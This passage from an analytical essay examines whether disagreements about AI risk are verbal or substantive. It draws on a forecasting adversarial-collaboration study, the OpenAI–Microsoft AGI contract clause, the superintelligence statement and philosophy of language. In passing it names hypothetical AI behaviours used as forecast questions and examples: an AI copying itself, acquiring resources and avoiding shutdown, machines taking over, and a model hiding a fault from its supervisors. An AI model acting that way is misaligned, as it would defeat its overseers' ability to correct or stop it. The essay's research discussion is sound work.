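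So these researchers disagreed about extinction mostly in response to the same wording, though they may have interpreted it differently. For example, "severe disempowerment" could mean living under machine rulers or just depending on machines for nearly everything. A survey can give everyone the same wording, but people have to be able to ask each other questions to settle on one meaning.

### Eight weeks under one definition

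People often sum up their view of AI risk as a "p(doom)", their probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), experts' figures range from 0 per cent (Yann LeCun) to almost 100 (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy), with Geoffrey Hinton at about 50. But the meaning of "doom" also varies. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists human extinction, permanent disempowerment and the collapse of civilisation, so two people with very different figures might be estimating the chances of different events.

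*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a Forecasting Research Institute study in which participants couldn't easily talk past each other. The institute paid 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk to argue for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and all eleven had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 per cent. The other eleven were safety researchers and generalists who were concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the project, had suggested many of them.

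Everyone forecast the same event, an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a fall in the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or in the population below one million, that lasted at least a million years. The sceptics read background material on AI risk and questioned experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. Sceptics and concerned participants debated on an online forum and met one-to-one every two weeks to summarise each other's views and look for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

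| Forecast | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes at least one of several very bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
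| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force deciding the future | 2450 | 2045 |

After eight weeks, the highest forecast among the sceptics was 2 per cent and the lowest among the concerned participants was 2.4 per cent. Six concerned participants had lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to governments and the public taking AI more seriously after GPT-4, not to anything the sceptics had said.

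This is the best evidence that much of the disagreement about AI risk is not verbal. If the two groups had only meant different things by "catastrophe", a shared definition should have brought them together. Both groups also thought that "AGI", in the sense given in the fourth row, would very probably exist by 2100, but they disagreed about what would happen next. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, they differed mainly over how soon AI will far surpass people in everything relevant, how often it will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond.

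A shared definition can also hide people's views about outcomes it excludes. If machines took permanent control of the world but kept billions of people alive and prosperous, that would count as a catastrophe under the five-premise argument, but not under this study's definition. One concerned participant lowered their forecast partly because they had come to think that an AI "takeover" was more likely relative to an existential catastrophe. A sceptic who thinks that killing everyone is too difficult might still expect a takeover, and the headline forecasts wouldn't show this.

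The thousand-year question shows how much the choice of question can matter. It covered extinction, a halving of the population and a collapse in human well-being, and the two groups gave almost the same answer. Suppose that a sceptic and a concerned participant argue about the sentence "AI is a grave threat to humanity", which mentions no date. The sceptic may reject it because they are thinking of this century, although they give a 30 per cent chance of something terrible in the next ten. That part of their dispute would be verbal. They would still disagree about timing, and someone deciding what to do about AI now needs to know who is right about that. (The question changed both the period and the list of outcomes, so we can't tell which of them did more to close the gap.)

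At the end of the study, Rosenberg and colleagues asked all participants for the other side's best arguments, and the summaries quite closely matched what that side had said. This counts against simple misunderstanding, but people can repeat a phrase accurately and still understand it differently. Both groups listed the likelihood of "instrumental convergence" among the arguments for concern, but the phrase alone doesn't show which of Thorstad's two claims a person had in mind. One concerned participant's summary of the sceptical case included the complaint that the arguments for concern rest on "vague, ambiguous concepts" such as intelligence.

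### Why the cruxes explained so little

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and forecast 33 of them. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between the forecasts of a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

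In an illustration from the report, a concerned person starts with a forecast of 25 per cent and gives a certain finding a 20 per cent chance of coming true. Their forecast will fall to 6.2 per cent if it does and rise to 29.7 per cent if it doesn't. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is 25 per cent, as it has to be for anyone whose forecasts are consistent. The same rule means that a sceptic at 0.1 per cent can't give more than a 10 per cent chance to ending up at 1 per cent or above, because that alone would put their present forecast above 0.1 per cent. So a near-term question could hardly have closed much of the gap by raising the sceptics' forecasts, however well the organisers had chosen it.

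The low figure therefore doesn't mean that the other 95 per cent of the disagreement is verbal or beyond the reach of evidence. The participants considered one question at a time, and nobody asked what they would think if several surprising things happened together. More evidence could also arrive between 2030 and 2100.

Some of the remaining disagreement might still come from how people read the questions, even though Rosenberg and colleagues worded them with unusual care. They give the example "Will an AI resist being shut down?" Someone who expects AI to be dangerous may picture a system defying a powerful government, while a sceptic may picture one that meets the criteria on a technicality. Both could answer yes, but only one would be alarmed. In that case, even more careful wording would help.

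A newer survey by the institute raises the opposite worry, that experts who disagree may appear to agree. It offered them three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030, slow, moderate and rapid, with no "none of these" option. Someone who expects rapid progress in mathematics and slow progress in robotics has to pick whichever seems closest, as does someone who expects the reverse, and both might pick "moderate".

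### Forecasts that have come due

Some questions leave little room for a dispute about words, and a few now have answers. In the institute's 2022 tournament, AI experts expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2030, and superforecasters expected it by 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Disputing whether they "won", since they weren't official contestants, wouldn't make a forecast of 2035 accurate. The researchers in the 2023 survey thought AI would take 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and an internal OpenAI model produced its Navier–Stokes proof in 2026.

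The superforecasters and the experts disagreed about the machines themselves, and both groups misjudged the date of the Olympiad result, the superforecasters by ten years and the experts by five. Clearer definitions of "intelligence" would not have improved either group's forecast.

The resolved questions show that some disagreements about AI progress are factual, but they don't establish that the experts are also right about extinction. In the tournament, the median expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent, although the two groups often agreed about the near future. In the later study, progress in many AI abilities turned out to be a surprisingly weak crux. A sceptic whose forecast rests on the difficulty of killing everyone can admit to having been badly wrong about AI's mathematical ability and barely change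 that forecast. The two sides' disagreement about catastrophe may therefore not depend on AI progress.

### Do sceptics just not know the concepts?

Many experts may be unworried about AI risk because they have never learned what terms like "instrumental convergence" or "alignment" mean. Severin Field's survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), gives this idea some support. It found that many skilled machine-learning researchers have had limited exposure to the main concepts of AI safety, and that those who know them least are also the least concerned. Grace and colleagues also found that people who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates of it.

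But someone who has never heard of instrumental convergence can't be using the term in a different sense. They may have missed an argument, which calls for a different remedy from a verbal dispute. The correlation could also arise because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, while those who find the first few arguments unconvincing have less reason to go on. The sceptics in the institute's study read the arguments, spent two months discussing them and could explain them well, and their median forecast moved from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. They were mostly forecasters rather than machine-learning researchers, so the same reading might affect Field's respondents more.

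According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, Field's survey also found two camps. One sees AI as a controllable tool and has a low p(doom), and the other sees it as an uncontrollable agent and has a high one. Their views on whether AI is controllable probably explain most of this difference. Anyone who thinks that advanced AI will be uncontrollable has already accepted a large part of the argument for catastrophe, so we should expect them to give catastrophe a high probability. To find out whether it also matters if people see AI as a tool or an agent, a survey would have to include controllable agents and uncontrollable tools.

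### How to measure the verbal share

None of these studies applied the method of elimination to particular people who disagree. A study could do so without new technology or an enormous budget.

Researchers would first ask a large group of people how confident they are, from 0 to 100, in sentences such as "AGI is already here" or "Superintelligent AI would escape human control". They would pair up people whose answers to a sentence are far apart, then match each pair with another that disagrees about the same sentence by about the same amount and has a similar background. They would toss a coin to decide which of the two pairs has to stop using the contested word.

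A moderator would bar that pair from using the word or its synonyms and ask each person to rewrite the sentence without them, keeping what they meant by it. Both people would then rate both new sentences. The matched pair would discuss the original sentence for the same amount of time, with the word still allowed, and rate it again.

Let g₀ be the gap between two people's ratings of the original sentence, and let g₁ and g₂ be the gaps between their ratings of the two rewritten ones. A simple measure of how verbal their dispute is would be:

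verbal share = 1 − (g₁ + g₂) / 2g₀

The table gives some invented scores.

| Pair | g₀ | g₁ | g₂ | Verbal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth and Omar, when they agree about what Astra can do but mean different things by "AGI" | 80 | 5 | 5 | 94% |
| Yahya and Nadia, who differ both about the word "planet" and about Pluto's orbit | 80 | 0 | 80 | 50% |
| Two people who mean the same by "AGI" and disagree about Astra | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0% |

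The 50 per cent figure for Yahya and Nadia is a little arbitrary because it weights their two meanings equally, so researchers should also publish the two gaps separately.

The matched pairs, who can still use the word, are essential because people whose answers are unusually far apart tend to give less extreme answers the second time, whatever happens in between. They may also move closer together out of politeness. If the gap shrinks by 30 points among pairs who can't use the word and by 10 among pairs who can, only about 20 points of the change are due to the ban.

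The experimenters should also check whether each person gives their *own* rewritten sentence the same rating as the original. A rewritten sentence will often be longer and more concrete, and concreteness alone can change a forecast, as it may have done in the survey of AI researchers when respondents had to think about surgeons and truck drivers. If Omar is 10 per cent confident that AGI is here but 40 per cent confident in his own paraphrase of that claim, then either the paraphrase is bad or the format changed his answer, and the pair's score can't be trusted.

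Each pair would also have to look for a new sentence that one of them accepts and the other rejects, because the ratings alone would not show whether a dispute had dissolved or moved elsewhere. Judges who don't know the pair's other answers could check that the sentence avoids the barred word and isn't just another verbal dispute. Each person would also say how they would rate the original sentence if the new one were true, and how they would rate it if the new one were false. If neither person's rating depends on whether the new sentence is true, they have found a new disagreement, not the source of the old one.

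Some pairs will be unable to state their disagreement without the disputed word, yet insist that they disagree. The researchers shouldn't immediately count these disputes as verbal. A second session a week later would show how many of the pairs had only needed more time. The remaining disputes might be bedrock ones.

Asking people whether the conversation changed their minds would be a poor substitute for all this, because someone who discovers that they were arguing about a word may not have changed their mind about anything. When researchers who had taken part in adversarial collaborations answered that question for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent reported some change, 24 per cent reported none, and 41 per cent said it was "complicated".

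The study should include some pairs who gave nearly the same rating at the start. If their ratings of the rewritten sentences are far apart, they had a verbal agreement. (For these pairs one should compare the gaps directly, since dividing by a very small g₀ would give absurd results.)

With 200 pairs giving up the word, the researchers could estimate, to within about 7 percentage points, the share of disputes that dissolve. At an hour per pair, that would take 200 hours of moderated conversation, or 400 with the matched pairs, compared with about 35 hours of moderated calls in the institute's study. The result would hold only for the kind of people who took part. Podcast guests, safety researchers and members of the public may well differ in how often they talk past each other, so the study would be worth running separately for each group.

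## When does an argument over the word matter in itself?

Suppose two people took part in a study like that and scored close to 100 per cent. They would agree about the machines and disagree only about a word, but they might still have good reason to go on arguing.

Chalmers gives the example of a Monty Python sketch in which a man who has paid five pounds for an argument complains that he is getting only contradiction. The two men may differ only over what counts as an "argument", but they can't set the question aside, because it determines whether the customer got what he paid for. The same is true of laws and promises. If a law sets a penalty for murder, someone has to decide what "murder" covers, even when everyone agrees about what the accused did.

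Words can also matter because of the approval or alarm they carry. A philosopher can distinguish two senses of "torture" and point out that an act is torture in one sense and not in the other. But people condemn what they call torture, so even though the dispute is about a word, the sense they adopt can affect whether they condemn the act.

### Arguing about a word by using it

People in such disputes rarely mention that they are arguing about a word. The philosopher Peter Ludlow once heard a sports radio programme about a list of the greatest athletes of the twentieth century, which included the racehorse Secretariat. Some listeners rang in to complain that a horse didn't belong on the list, and the host defended the choice. They all knew how fast Secretariat had run and which races he had won, so they were arguing about whether the word "athlete" could apply to a horse.

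Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, suggest that the callers and the host meant different things by "athlete". One side consistently applied the word to animals and the other consistently didn't, so each may have said something true in its own sense. But by using the word its own way, each side also recommended that use. "We should call Secretariat an athlete" and "we should not call Secretariat an athlete" conflict, although nobody on the programme said either sentence. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, a dispute in which people argue over how to use a word by using it.

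People often disagree even though everything they literally say is true. If one person says that there is one proton in a helium nucleus and another says "No, there are two", they disagree. Yet on a standard theory of number words, "one" literally means "at least one", so both statements are true. The conflict is between what the speakers convey, since the first implies that there is only one proton.

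Some disputes about words are about how people actually speak. Two locals have this kind of dispute if a visitor asks what counts as tall in their country and they give different answers. Plunkett and Sundell call such a dispute descriptive, unlike a negotiation, which is about how people *should* speak.

The callers and the host could try the subscript gambit. They would soon agree that Secretariat was an athlete-1, a term that includes animals, but not an athlete-2, a term that excludes them. But the list was of the greatest "athletes", with no subscript, and the admiration that went with it was attached to that word. Anyone who accepted the subscripts would give up a way to influence listeners. Plunkett and Sundell think that restating a dispute in neutral terms suits a philosophy seminar better than a radio programme or a political rally. For the same reason, a negotiation can continue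 after the two sides discover that they mean different things. Rudolph (2023), in *Contested Metalinguistic Negotiation*, treats this as a way to tell negotiations from merely verbal disputes, which end once the difference is clear.

The stakes are higher with "torture". One speaker might follow the United Nations, which counts inflicting severe suffering to punish people or get information from them as torture. Another might follow a definition the US Justice Department once used, which required pain as intense as that accompanying death, organ failure or permanent damage to a significant bodily function. They could agree about exactly what waterboarding does to a person and still disagree about whether it is torture. Whoever wins that argument has some influence over what interrogators are allowed to do.

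### Can negotiation explain disputes about value?

Sundell later proposed that disputes about whether something is beautiful or tasty could also be metalinguistic negotiations. Marques objects in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* (2017) that such a negotiation is neither sufficient nor necessary for a real dispute about value.

To show that it isn't sufficient, Marques imagines an ignorant and self-seeking art critic who has always refused to praise a certain painter. After she seduces him, he writes that her painting is beautiful. His reasons for using the word serve his purposes in the conversation but have nothing to do with the painting. If he argued with a colleague over whether to call it "beautiful", they could be negotiating about the word without disputing anything aesthetic.

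People can also disagree without negotiating over how to use a word. Two strangers with no common project can disagree about whether a painting is beautiful, even if neither has a view on how people should use "beautiful". Marques cites experiments which suggest that the standard for "beautiful", unlike the standard for "tall", doesn't depend on the immediate conversation.

Plunkett and Sundell could reply with points they made against other critics. *Metalinguistic Negotiation and Matters of Language* (2022) distinguishes the disagreements people have from the one they immediately express. The callers may have expressed a disagreement about the word "athlete" while also disagreeing about how much honour animals deserve, which they cared about far more. In *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation* (2023), Plunkett and Sundell say that people negotiate from all sorts of motives, such as winning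 an election, silencing someone, showing which group they belong to or having fun. On their account, which doesn't assume good faith, the art critic is a negotiator with bad reasons.

The reply answers the critic well, as long as nobody claims that every negotiation is about value. It is less successful with the two strangers. Plunkett and Sundell could say that the strangers already disagree about which concept should guide them, and would start negotiating over the word if they met. That is plausible for some words, but Santos (2021), in *Negotiating Value*, doubts that it works for all. People in a society that accepted torture could dispute what counts as "torture" without raising any moral question, but it is hard to imagine a society where the same was true of a dispute over what is "wrong". Santos concludes that the moral content must be part of the meaning of "wrong" itself.

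Marques and Santos seem right that negotiation can't fully account for disputes about value. For AI, though, we only need to know whether *some* disputes are negotiations, and "AGI" is much more like "torture" or "athlete" than like "wrong". Money, prestige and fear are attached to "AGI" rather than another word by historical accident. Marques's art critic example is also a useful warning that people may fight hard over whether something is AGI for reasons unrelated to what it can do.

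### The clause about AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft once had reason to argue over the word "AGI". Under the original terms of their partnership, Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had attained it. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the companies had also agreed on a financial test, under which OpenAI would have AGI only when its systems could earn its earliest investors about $100 billion in profit. This would be a strange definition for a scientist to use, since a fairly stupid machine might be very profitable. But two companies that want to avoid a lawsuit could reasonably prefer it to the definition in OpenAI's charter, because profits are easier to estimate than "most economically valuable work".

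They revised the agreement in October 2025. OpenAI could no longer settle the matter alone, because a panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. According to OpenAI's statement, the company would go on sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. Microsoft could use OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI itself, but until someone declared AGI, its models would be subject to limits on computing power. (The limits were much higher than anything used to train the leading models of the time.)

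These terms gave OpenAI a financial reason to want AGI to arrive early, and Microsoft a reason to want it late. If the two companies had disagreed about whether a new model was AGI, they couldn't have settled the dispute by replacing the word with "AGI-1" and "AGI-2", because the payments would stop only if the model counted as "AGI". Each company could have argued its case sincerely or, like the art critic, for reasons unrelated to the model.

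In Plunkett and Sundell's terms, the panel's job would have been descriptive. It would have had to establish what the contract meant by "AGI" and whether the model met that definition. The members' own opinions about how to use the word should have made no difference, but in practice the two could easily have been hard to separate. Rudolph describes a case in which people couldn't agree on which kind of question they were arguing about. The *New York Times Magazine*'s 1619 Project stated that protecting slavery was one of the primary reasons American colonists declared independence. A group of historians called this a factual error, while the magazine's editor regarded it as interpretation, partly because it isn't obvious how many colonists must have a reason before it counts as one of "the colonists'" reasons. A vague clause in a definition of AGI could produce the same kind of dispute,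 with much more money involved.

Rudolph argues that whether a sentence states a fact or proposes a way of using words depends on what the people in the conversation already take as settled. Before a panel with a fixed definition, "this model is AGI" would mostly be a factual claim. At a press briefing where nobody has defined the term, the same sentence may be mostly a proposal about how to use it.

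The panel apparently never had to decide. In a February 2026 joint statement quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), OpenAI and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved "remains the same". Two months later they changed the deal again, which OpenAI (2026) said was meant to give both companies more certainty. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and Microsoft has stopped sharing revenue with OpenAI. Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean the end of the AGI clause, and eWeek's *Microsoft and OpenAI Rewrote Their Marriage Contract* also called it more important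 than it sounds.

The companies had in effect applied the method of elimination to their contract by replacing the contested word with dates and amounts of money. This works well if the two sides mainly want to know how much one of them will pay and for how long.

However, dates don't serve the purpose of the original exclusion, which was to keep an exceptionally powerful technology out of ordinary commercial arrangements. If OpenAI builds a machine in 2028 that can do almost any job, Microsoft's licence will still run through 2032, just as it would if progress had stopped. Someone who valued the exclusion can therefore object to the substance of the new terms rather than the wording. The companies could have met this objection by replacing "AGI" with a list of tests that would trigger the exclusion, but they would then have had to agree on the tests.

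In October 2025, the payments depended on the answer to "Is it AGI?", so dismissing the question as semantics would have meant ignoring its financial consequences. By September 2026 no payment depended on the answer, and Greg Brockman could be vague about AGI at the launch of GPT-6 Astra without raising a legal issue with Microsoft.

### Should researchers stop aiming at AGI?

The word can direct money without appearing in a contract. In *Stop treating "AGI" as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul, Hancox-Li and colleagues (2025) argue that the term makes it harder for researchers to choose good goals. They describe six "traps", several of which concern meaning. One is the illusion of consensus, in which people who share the word believe they share an aim. Koch's two prime ministers had the same kind of verbal agreement, but here it extends across a whole field. Another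 trap is to treat the choice of a goal as purely technical when it also depends on ethical and political judgements. A third, which they call "generality debt", is to put off hard decisions about what a system is for by saying it will be general.

They hold that rival definitions of AGI express rival values, and examples are easy to find. On a natural reading, the "economically valuable" work in OpenAI's charter includes writing advertisements but not raising one's own children. The definitions by Hendrycks and colleagues and by Chollet give weight to other things, such as memory and efficient learning. The definitions describe different machines, and people who adopt one as a goal have a reason to build that machine rather than the others.

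Suppose a committee has a large grant to spend on "progress towards AGI". One member says that a system without long-term memory isn't AGI. Another says that such a system is AGI if it can do an office job. They understand each other's definitions and have read the same test results, but they keep arguing because the money would go to research on memory under the first definition and to research on office software under the second. Their argument is a metalinguistic negotiation. If the chair bars the word "AGI", they will have to say which research would do more good and for whom. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend something similar for the whole field. They want researchers to state specific goals, pursue many of them at once, and involve a wider range of people in choosing them.

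There is also a case for keeping a rough common word. Rast (2017), in *Metalinguistic Value Disagreement*, distinguishes a term's core meaning, the minimum that speakers must share in order to coordinate, from its "noumenal" meaning, what the term really means, which is supposed to capture some aspect of reality. Sharing the core meaning lets people argue about the noumenal one. Astronomers talked usefully about planets for centuries before they voted on a definition. Similarly, most people who use "AGI" have in mind a machine with something like the breadth of a human mind. That is enough for a minister, an engineer and a worried parent to recognise that they are discussing the same broad prospect. They might never discuss it if they first had to choose among a dozen precise terms.

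The second half of Rast's account fits "AGI" less well, because it is doubtful that the term has a real meaning to be discovered. Plunkett and Sundell compare a botanist, who calls a tomato a fruit, with a chef, who doesn't. They think the botanist's use is objectively better in a biology class, because it groups things that belong together in nature. Nobody has shown that any definition of AGI has this advantage over the others. Until someone does, the best definition will depend on what people want it for.

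The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because one is about AGI as a goal and the other is about AGI as a topic. People can discuss "the economy" without defining it, but a central bank told to "improve the economy" would need to know whether to aim at prices, jobs or growth. Similarly, "AGI" can name a subject well enough and still be a bad name for a target. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object mainly to its use as a target. Those who still want to aim at general systems can reply that one very capable all-purpose machine would help with most of the specific goals on anyone's list. That disagreement is about engineering and who would control the results, and it would remain if people stopped using the word "AGI".

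If the committee dismissed its argument as semantic and adopted the most familiar definition, it would still be spending the money according to somebody's values, but without having discussed them.

### What did the signatories of the superintelligence statement agree on?

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this will be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The first signatories probably did not all mean the same thing by "superintelligence". They included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

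People can support the same policy for different reasons, however, without their agreement being merely verbal. Some signatories may fear extinction, and others unemployment or a loss of human dignity, but they all want companies to refrain from building the same kind of machine, which the preamble describes as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Koch's prime ministers, by contrast, would have acted in opposite ways.

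The signatories may have agreed less about when to lift the prohibition. If research showed that such a machine would reliably obey people, someone who signed for fear of extinction might be satisfied, but someone who feared mass unemployment would not be, since an obedient machine can take jobs too. They might then disagree about whether public support was "strong", and about which public had to give it. The conditions are worded vaguely enough for people with quite different requirements to sign the same sentence, as often happens with political declarations. These differences will matter only if someone claims that the conditions have been met.

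The definition also covers more than some signatories may want to prohibit. If Bengio's proposed Scientist AI became better than all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, it would be a superintelligence according to the preamble, even though it isn't supposed to have goals. Bengio could say that it would have to meet the same two conditions. But a signatory who pictures superintelligence as a machine with its own goals might be surprised that the prohibition applied to Scientist AI.

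Meanwhile, AI companies were using the word "superintelligence" in other ways. In July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would build "personal superintelligence" to help people pursue their own goals. In November, Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, wrote that the company was working towards "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that always serves people and is often limited to a particular field, such as medicine. That same month, OpenAI wrote that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them.

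| Source | What the word emphasises | Would the prohibition apply? |
|---|---|---|
| The Statement | Performance far above all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | Yes |
| OpenAI | Capability so great that a failure of control could be catastrophic | Probably |
| Meta | Help for each person with their own goals | Unclear, because this doesn't specify how capable the system is |
| Microsoft | Advanced ability that stays under human control | Not to a system that excels only at medicine |

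OpenAI's position sounds close to the Statement's, and the two may well mean much the same thing by "superintelligence". The important difference is that OpenAI warns about *deploying* such systems, while the Statement would prohibit *developing* them. A company could build a superintelligence and still comply fully with OpenAI's warning by keeping it in the laboratory.

Microsoft's use makes control part of the definition. If "humanist superintelligence" always serves people, it can't escape from human control. A shipbuilder could likewise define a "superliner" as a huge ship that never sinks, but would still have to build one. Anyone who answers the Statement by saying that humanist superintelligence would be perfectly safe is right by definition, but hasn't shown that very capable AI can be made to fit the definition.

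People who use the word differently are also competing over what the public associates with it, whether or not they mean to. If the public comes to think of superintelligence as a brilliant diagnostician, a politician who hears a call to prohibit it will wonder why anyone would want that. Companies will find the word harder to use in advertising if people instead come to think of superintelligence as something that could end human control of the world.

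The signatories could avoid this competition by replacing the word with the preamble's description. The Statement would be longer but would work almost as well as a declaration. A legislature would find it harder to avoid the question, because a law needs a definition that a court can apply, and the preamble's would be a poor one. A law that prohibited only machines superior at "essentially all" cognitive tasks would permit the narrower machines that worry Dung, such as one that surpassed everybody at hacking, persuasion and military planning but was bad enough at other tasks.

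## Is what remains a disagreement about evidence, or something deeper?

Some of the disagreement about AI risk remains even when people agree on the terms. The sceptics and concerned participants who argued for eight weeks about one carefully defined event were still far apart at the end. They may need more evidence, or they may have no shared way of deciding what the evidence shows. Philosophers call the second kind of disagreement deep, and more evidence might not help to resolve it.

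### When argument runs out

*The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (Fogelin 2005, first published in 1985) starts with an ordinary exchange about shopping. One person is taking a certain road because he wants to pick up the fish last. His companion tells him to go to the supermarket last, so that the ice cream doesn't melt. He says the traffic that way is terrible at this hour, and she points out that it is Saturday. They can settle the matter because they share many beliefs and preferences that neither mentions, such as a preference for fresh fish over rotten fish.

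They also need shared procedures. Two baseball fans who disagree about which player hit more triples last year can look it up in the official record books. If one of them asks why anyone should trust those books, the other will hardly know what to say.

Ludwig Wittgenstein compared the beliefs we exempt from doubt to hinges, because our questions and doubts depend on them as a door depends on its hinges. Later writers call them hinge commitments. For example, a historian trying to date a letter takes for granted that the earth existed a hundred years ago.

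For Fogelin, a disagreement is deep when it comes from a clash between such underlying commitments. It need not be heated, and a disagreement can go unresolved without being deep, because one person is stubborn. Both sides of a deep disagreement may be unbiased, consistent and careful, and may accept all the same facts. For example, both sides of the American dispute over affirmative action quotas can accept the whole historical and statistical record, but one side assumes that only individuals have moral claims, and the other that social groups can have claims against other groups. Fogelin sees no way to decide between these assumptions. Like Wittgenstein, who wrote that "At the end of reasons comes persuasion," he concludes that no rational procedure can resolve a deep disagreement.

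Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, reports that Richard Feldman and several later writers dispute this conclusion and deny that underlying commitments pose any unusual difficulty for rational argument. The quota example gives them some support, because one can ask a defender of group claims whether a group would still have a claim after all its members had been fully compensated, and the answer might change someone's mind. So Fogelin probably goes too far in saying that argument becomes impossible. More plausibly, people sometimes share enough to argue but not enough to settle the dispute, and this could be true of people who argue about AI.

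### Running out of words and running out of standards

It is easy to confuse a deep disagreement with a bedrock dispute. The table sets both beside a verbal dispute.

| | What the parties lack | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal dispute | A shared meaning for some word | Does the man go round the squirrel? |
| Bedrock dispute | More basic words in which to restate the dispute | Is a mouse conscious? |
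| Deep disagreement | Shared standards for settling the dispute | Will the bridge hold, if an engineer says no and an oracle says yes? |

The bridge example adapts Wittgenstein's case of people who consult an oracle instead of a physicist. Both sides understand the words "bridge" and "hold", and could restate their dispute in terms of steel and weight. But they have no shared way of predicting what the bridge will do. Even if it collapsed, the oracle's followers might blame a curse.

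But a bedrock dispute need not be deep. Two people who disagree about whether mice are conscious might agree that a certain kind of brain activity would be strong evidence, and then look for it. Chalmers warns against assuming that nobody can argue for the claims in a bedrock dispute. A mouse's behaviour, for example, can be a reason to believe that it is conscious, even though describing the behaviour isn't a simpler way of saying that it is conscious.

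### Two apples and a Martian

A dispute may not be substantive even if nobody can restate it in other words. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, thinks Chalmers's exception for very basic words is too easy for philosophers to invoke. They mostly argue about fundamental questions, so they mostly use fundamental words and could claim the exception for almost any dispute about logic, truth or what exists.

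Cohnitz's argument uses an example from Chalmers. Two apples lie on a bare table. Humans say there are two objects on it. Martians, who count any combination of objects as a further object, say there are three. The obvious solution is to agree that the table holds two "h-objects" and three "m-objects". But suppose the human still insists that the third m-object doesn't *really* exist, and the Martian insists that it does. They have different concepts of existence, each too basic to analyse, and neither can acquire the other's. If they use the method of elimination, they will then find no simpler sentence to disagree about. Cohnitz thinks Chalmers would have to call their dispute substantive, although they are only talking past each other.

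Cohnitz therefore distinguishes two kinds of conceptual disagreement:

- A *shallow* conceptual disagreement would disappear if the parties separated meanings that all of them can grasp. This is the source of merely verbal disputes, which are easy to resolve once someone notices them.
- A *deep* conceptual disagreement would survive every such distinction that the parties are able to draw. But they do mean different things by at least one word, and would not have disagreed otherwise.

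("Deep" here refers to a difference in concepts. Fogelin uses it for a difference in underlying commitments.)

Cohnitz has identified a real limit of Chalmers's method, which gives the same result whether two people share a basic concept or have different ones. The example is not quite a counterexample to Chalmers, though, because he says that people have a bedrock dispute only if they use the basic word for the same concept, and the human and the Martian don't. He also says that when the method finds no restatement, we must determine in some other way whether the dispute is verbal. Cohnitz accepts that we need independent evidence to tell whether people share the concept, and leaves open what that evidence could be.

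### Are any of the AI words bedrock?

This problem would be serious for the debate about AI if "agent", "goal" or "intelligence" were as basic as "exists". There is reason to doubt that they are. The philosopher John Hawthorne and co-authors analyse an argument for existential risk with just two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. People can disagree about both premises without using any of the three words. A defence of the second premise would probably bring goals back in, but one can usually spell out a dispute about them too:

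- **"Agent."** Two managers disagree about whether their new scheduling software is an agent. Without the word, one says that it will rearrange everybody's shifts overnight, and the other says that it will wait for approval.
- **"Goal."** Two regulators disagree about whether a trading program has the goal of making money or just follows a rule. They can ask whether it would find another way to profit if the exchange banned its usual trades.
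- **"Intelligence."** Two engineers disagree about whether a model is more intelligent than the people who supervise it. They can ask whether it could hide a serious fault from them for a year.

Suppose the managers agreed about everything the software does and how it works, but still disagreed about whether it was an agent. They would normally be like Chalmers's two people who know all about an object but disagree about whether it is a car.

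An important exception is a manager who says that the software is not an agent because it has no experiences, and so doesn't really want anything. Or she may say that an agent must be able to deserve blame, and that nobody could blame this software for a bad rota. These thick senses of "agent" depend on consciousness and on a moral notion, both of which Chalmers considers candidates for bedrock. He notes that some philosophers would add mental states such as beliefs and desires. "Agent" itself is still not bedrock, because the manager has just explained it in more basic terms. But the dispute is now about consciousness or blame, and it may not be possible to restate that question any further.

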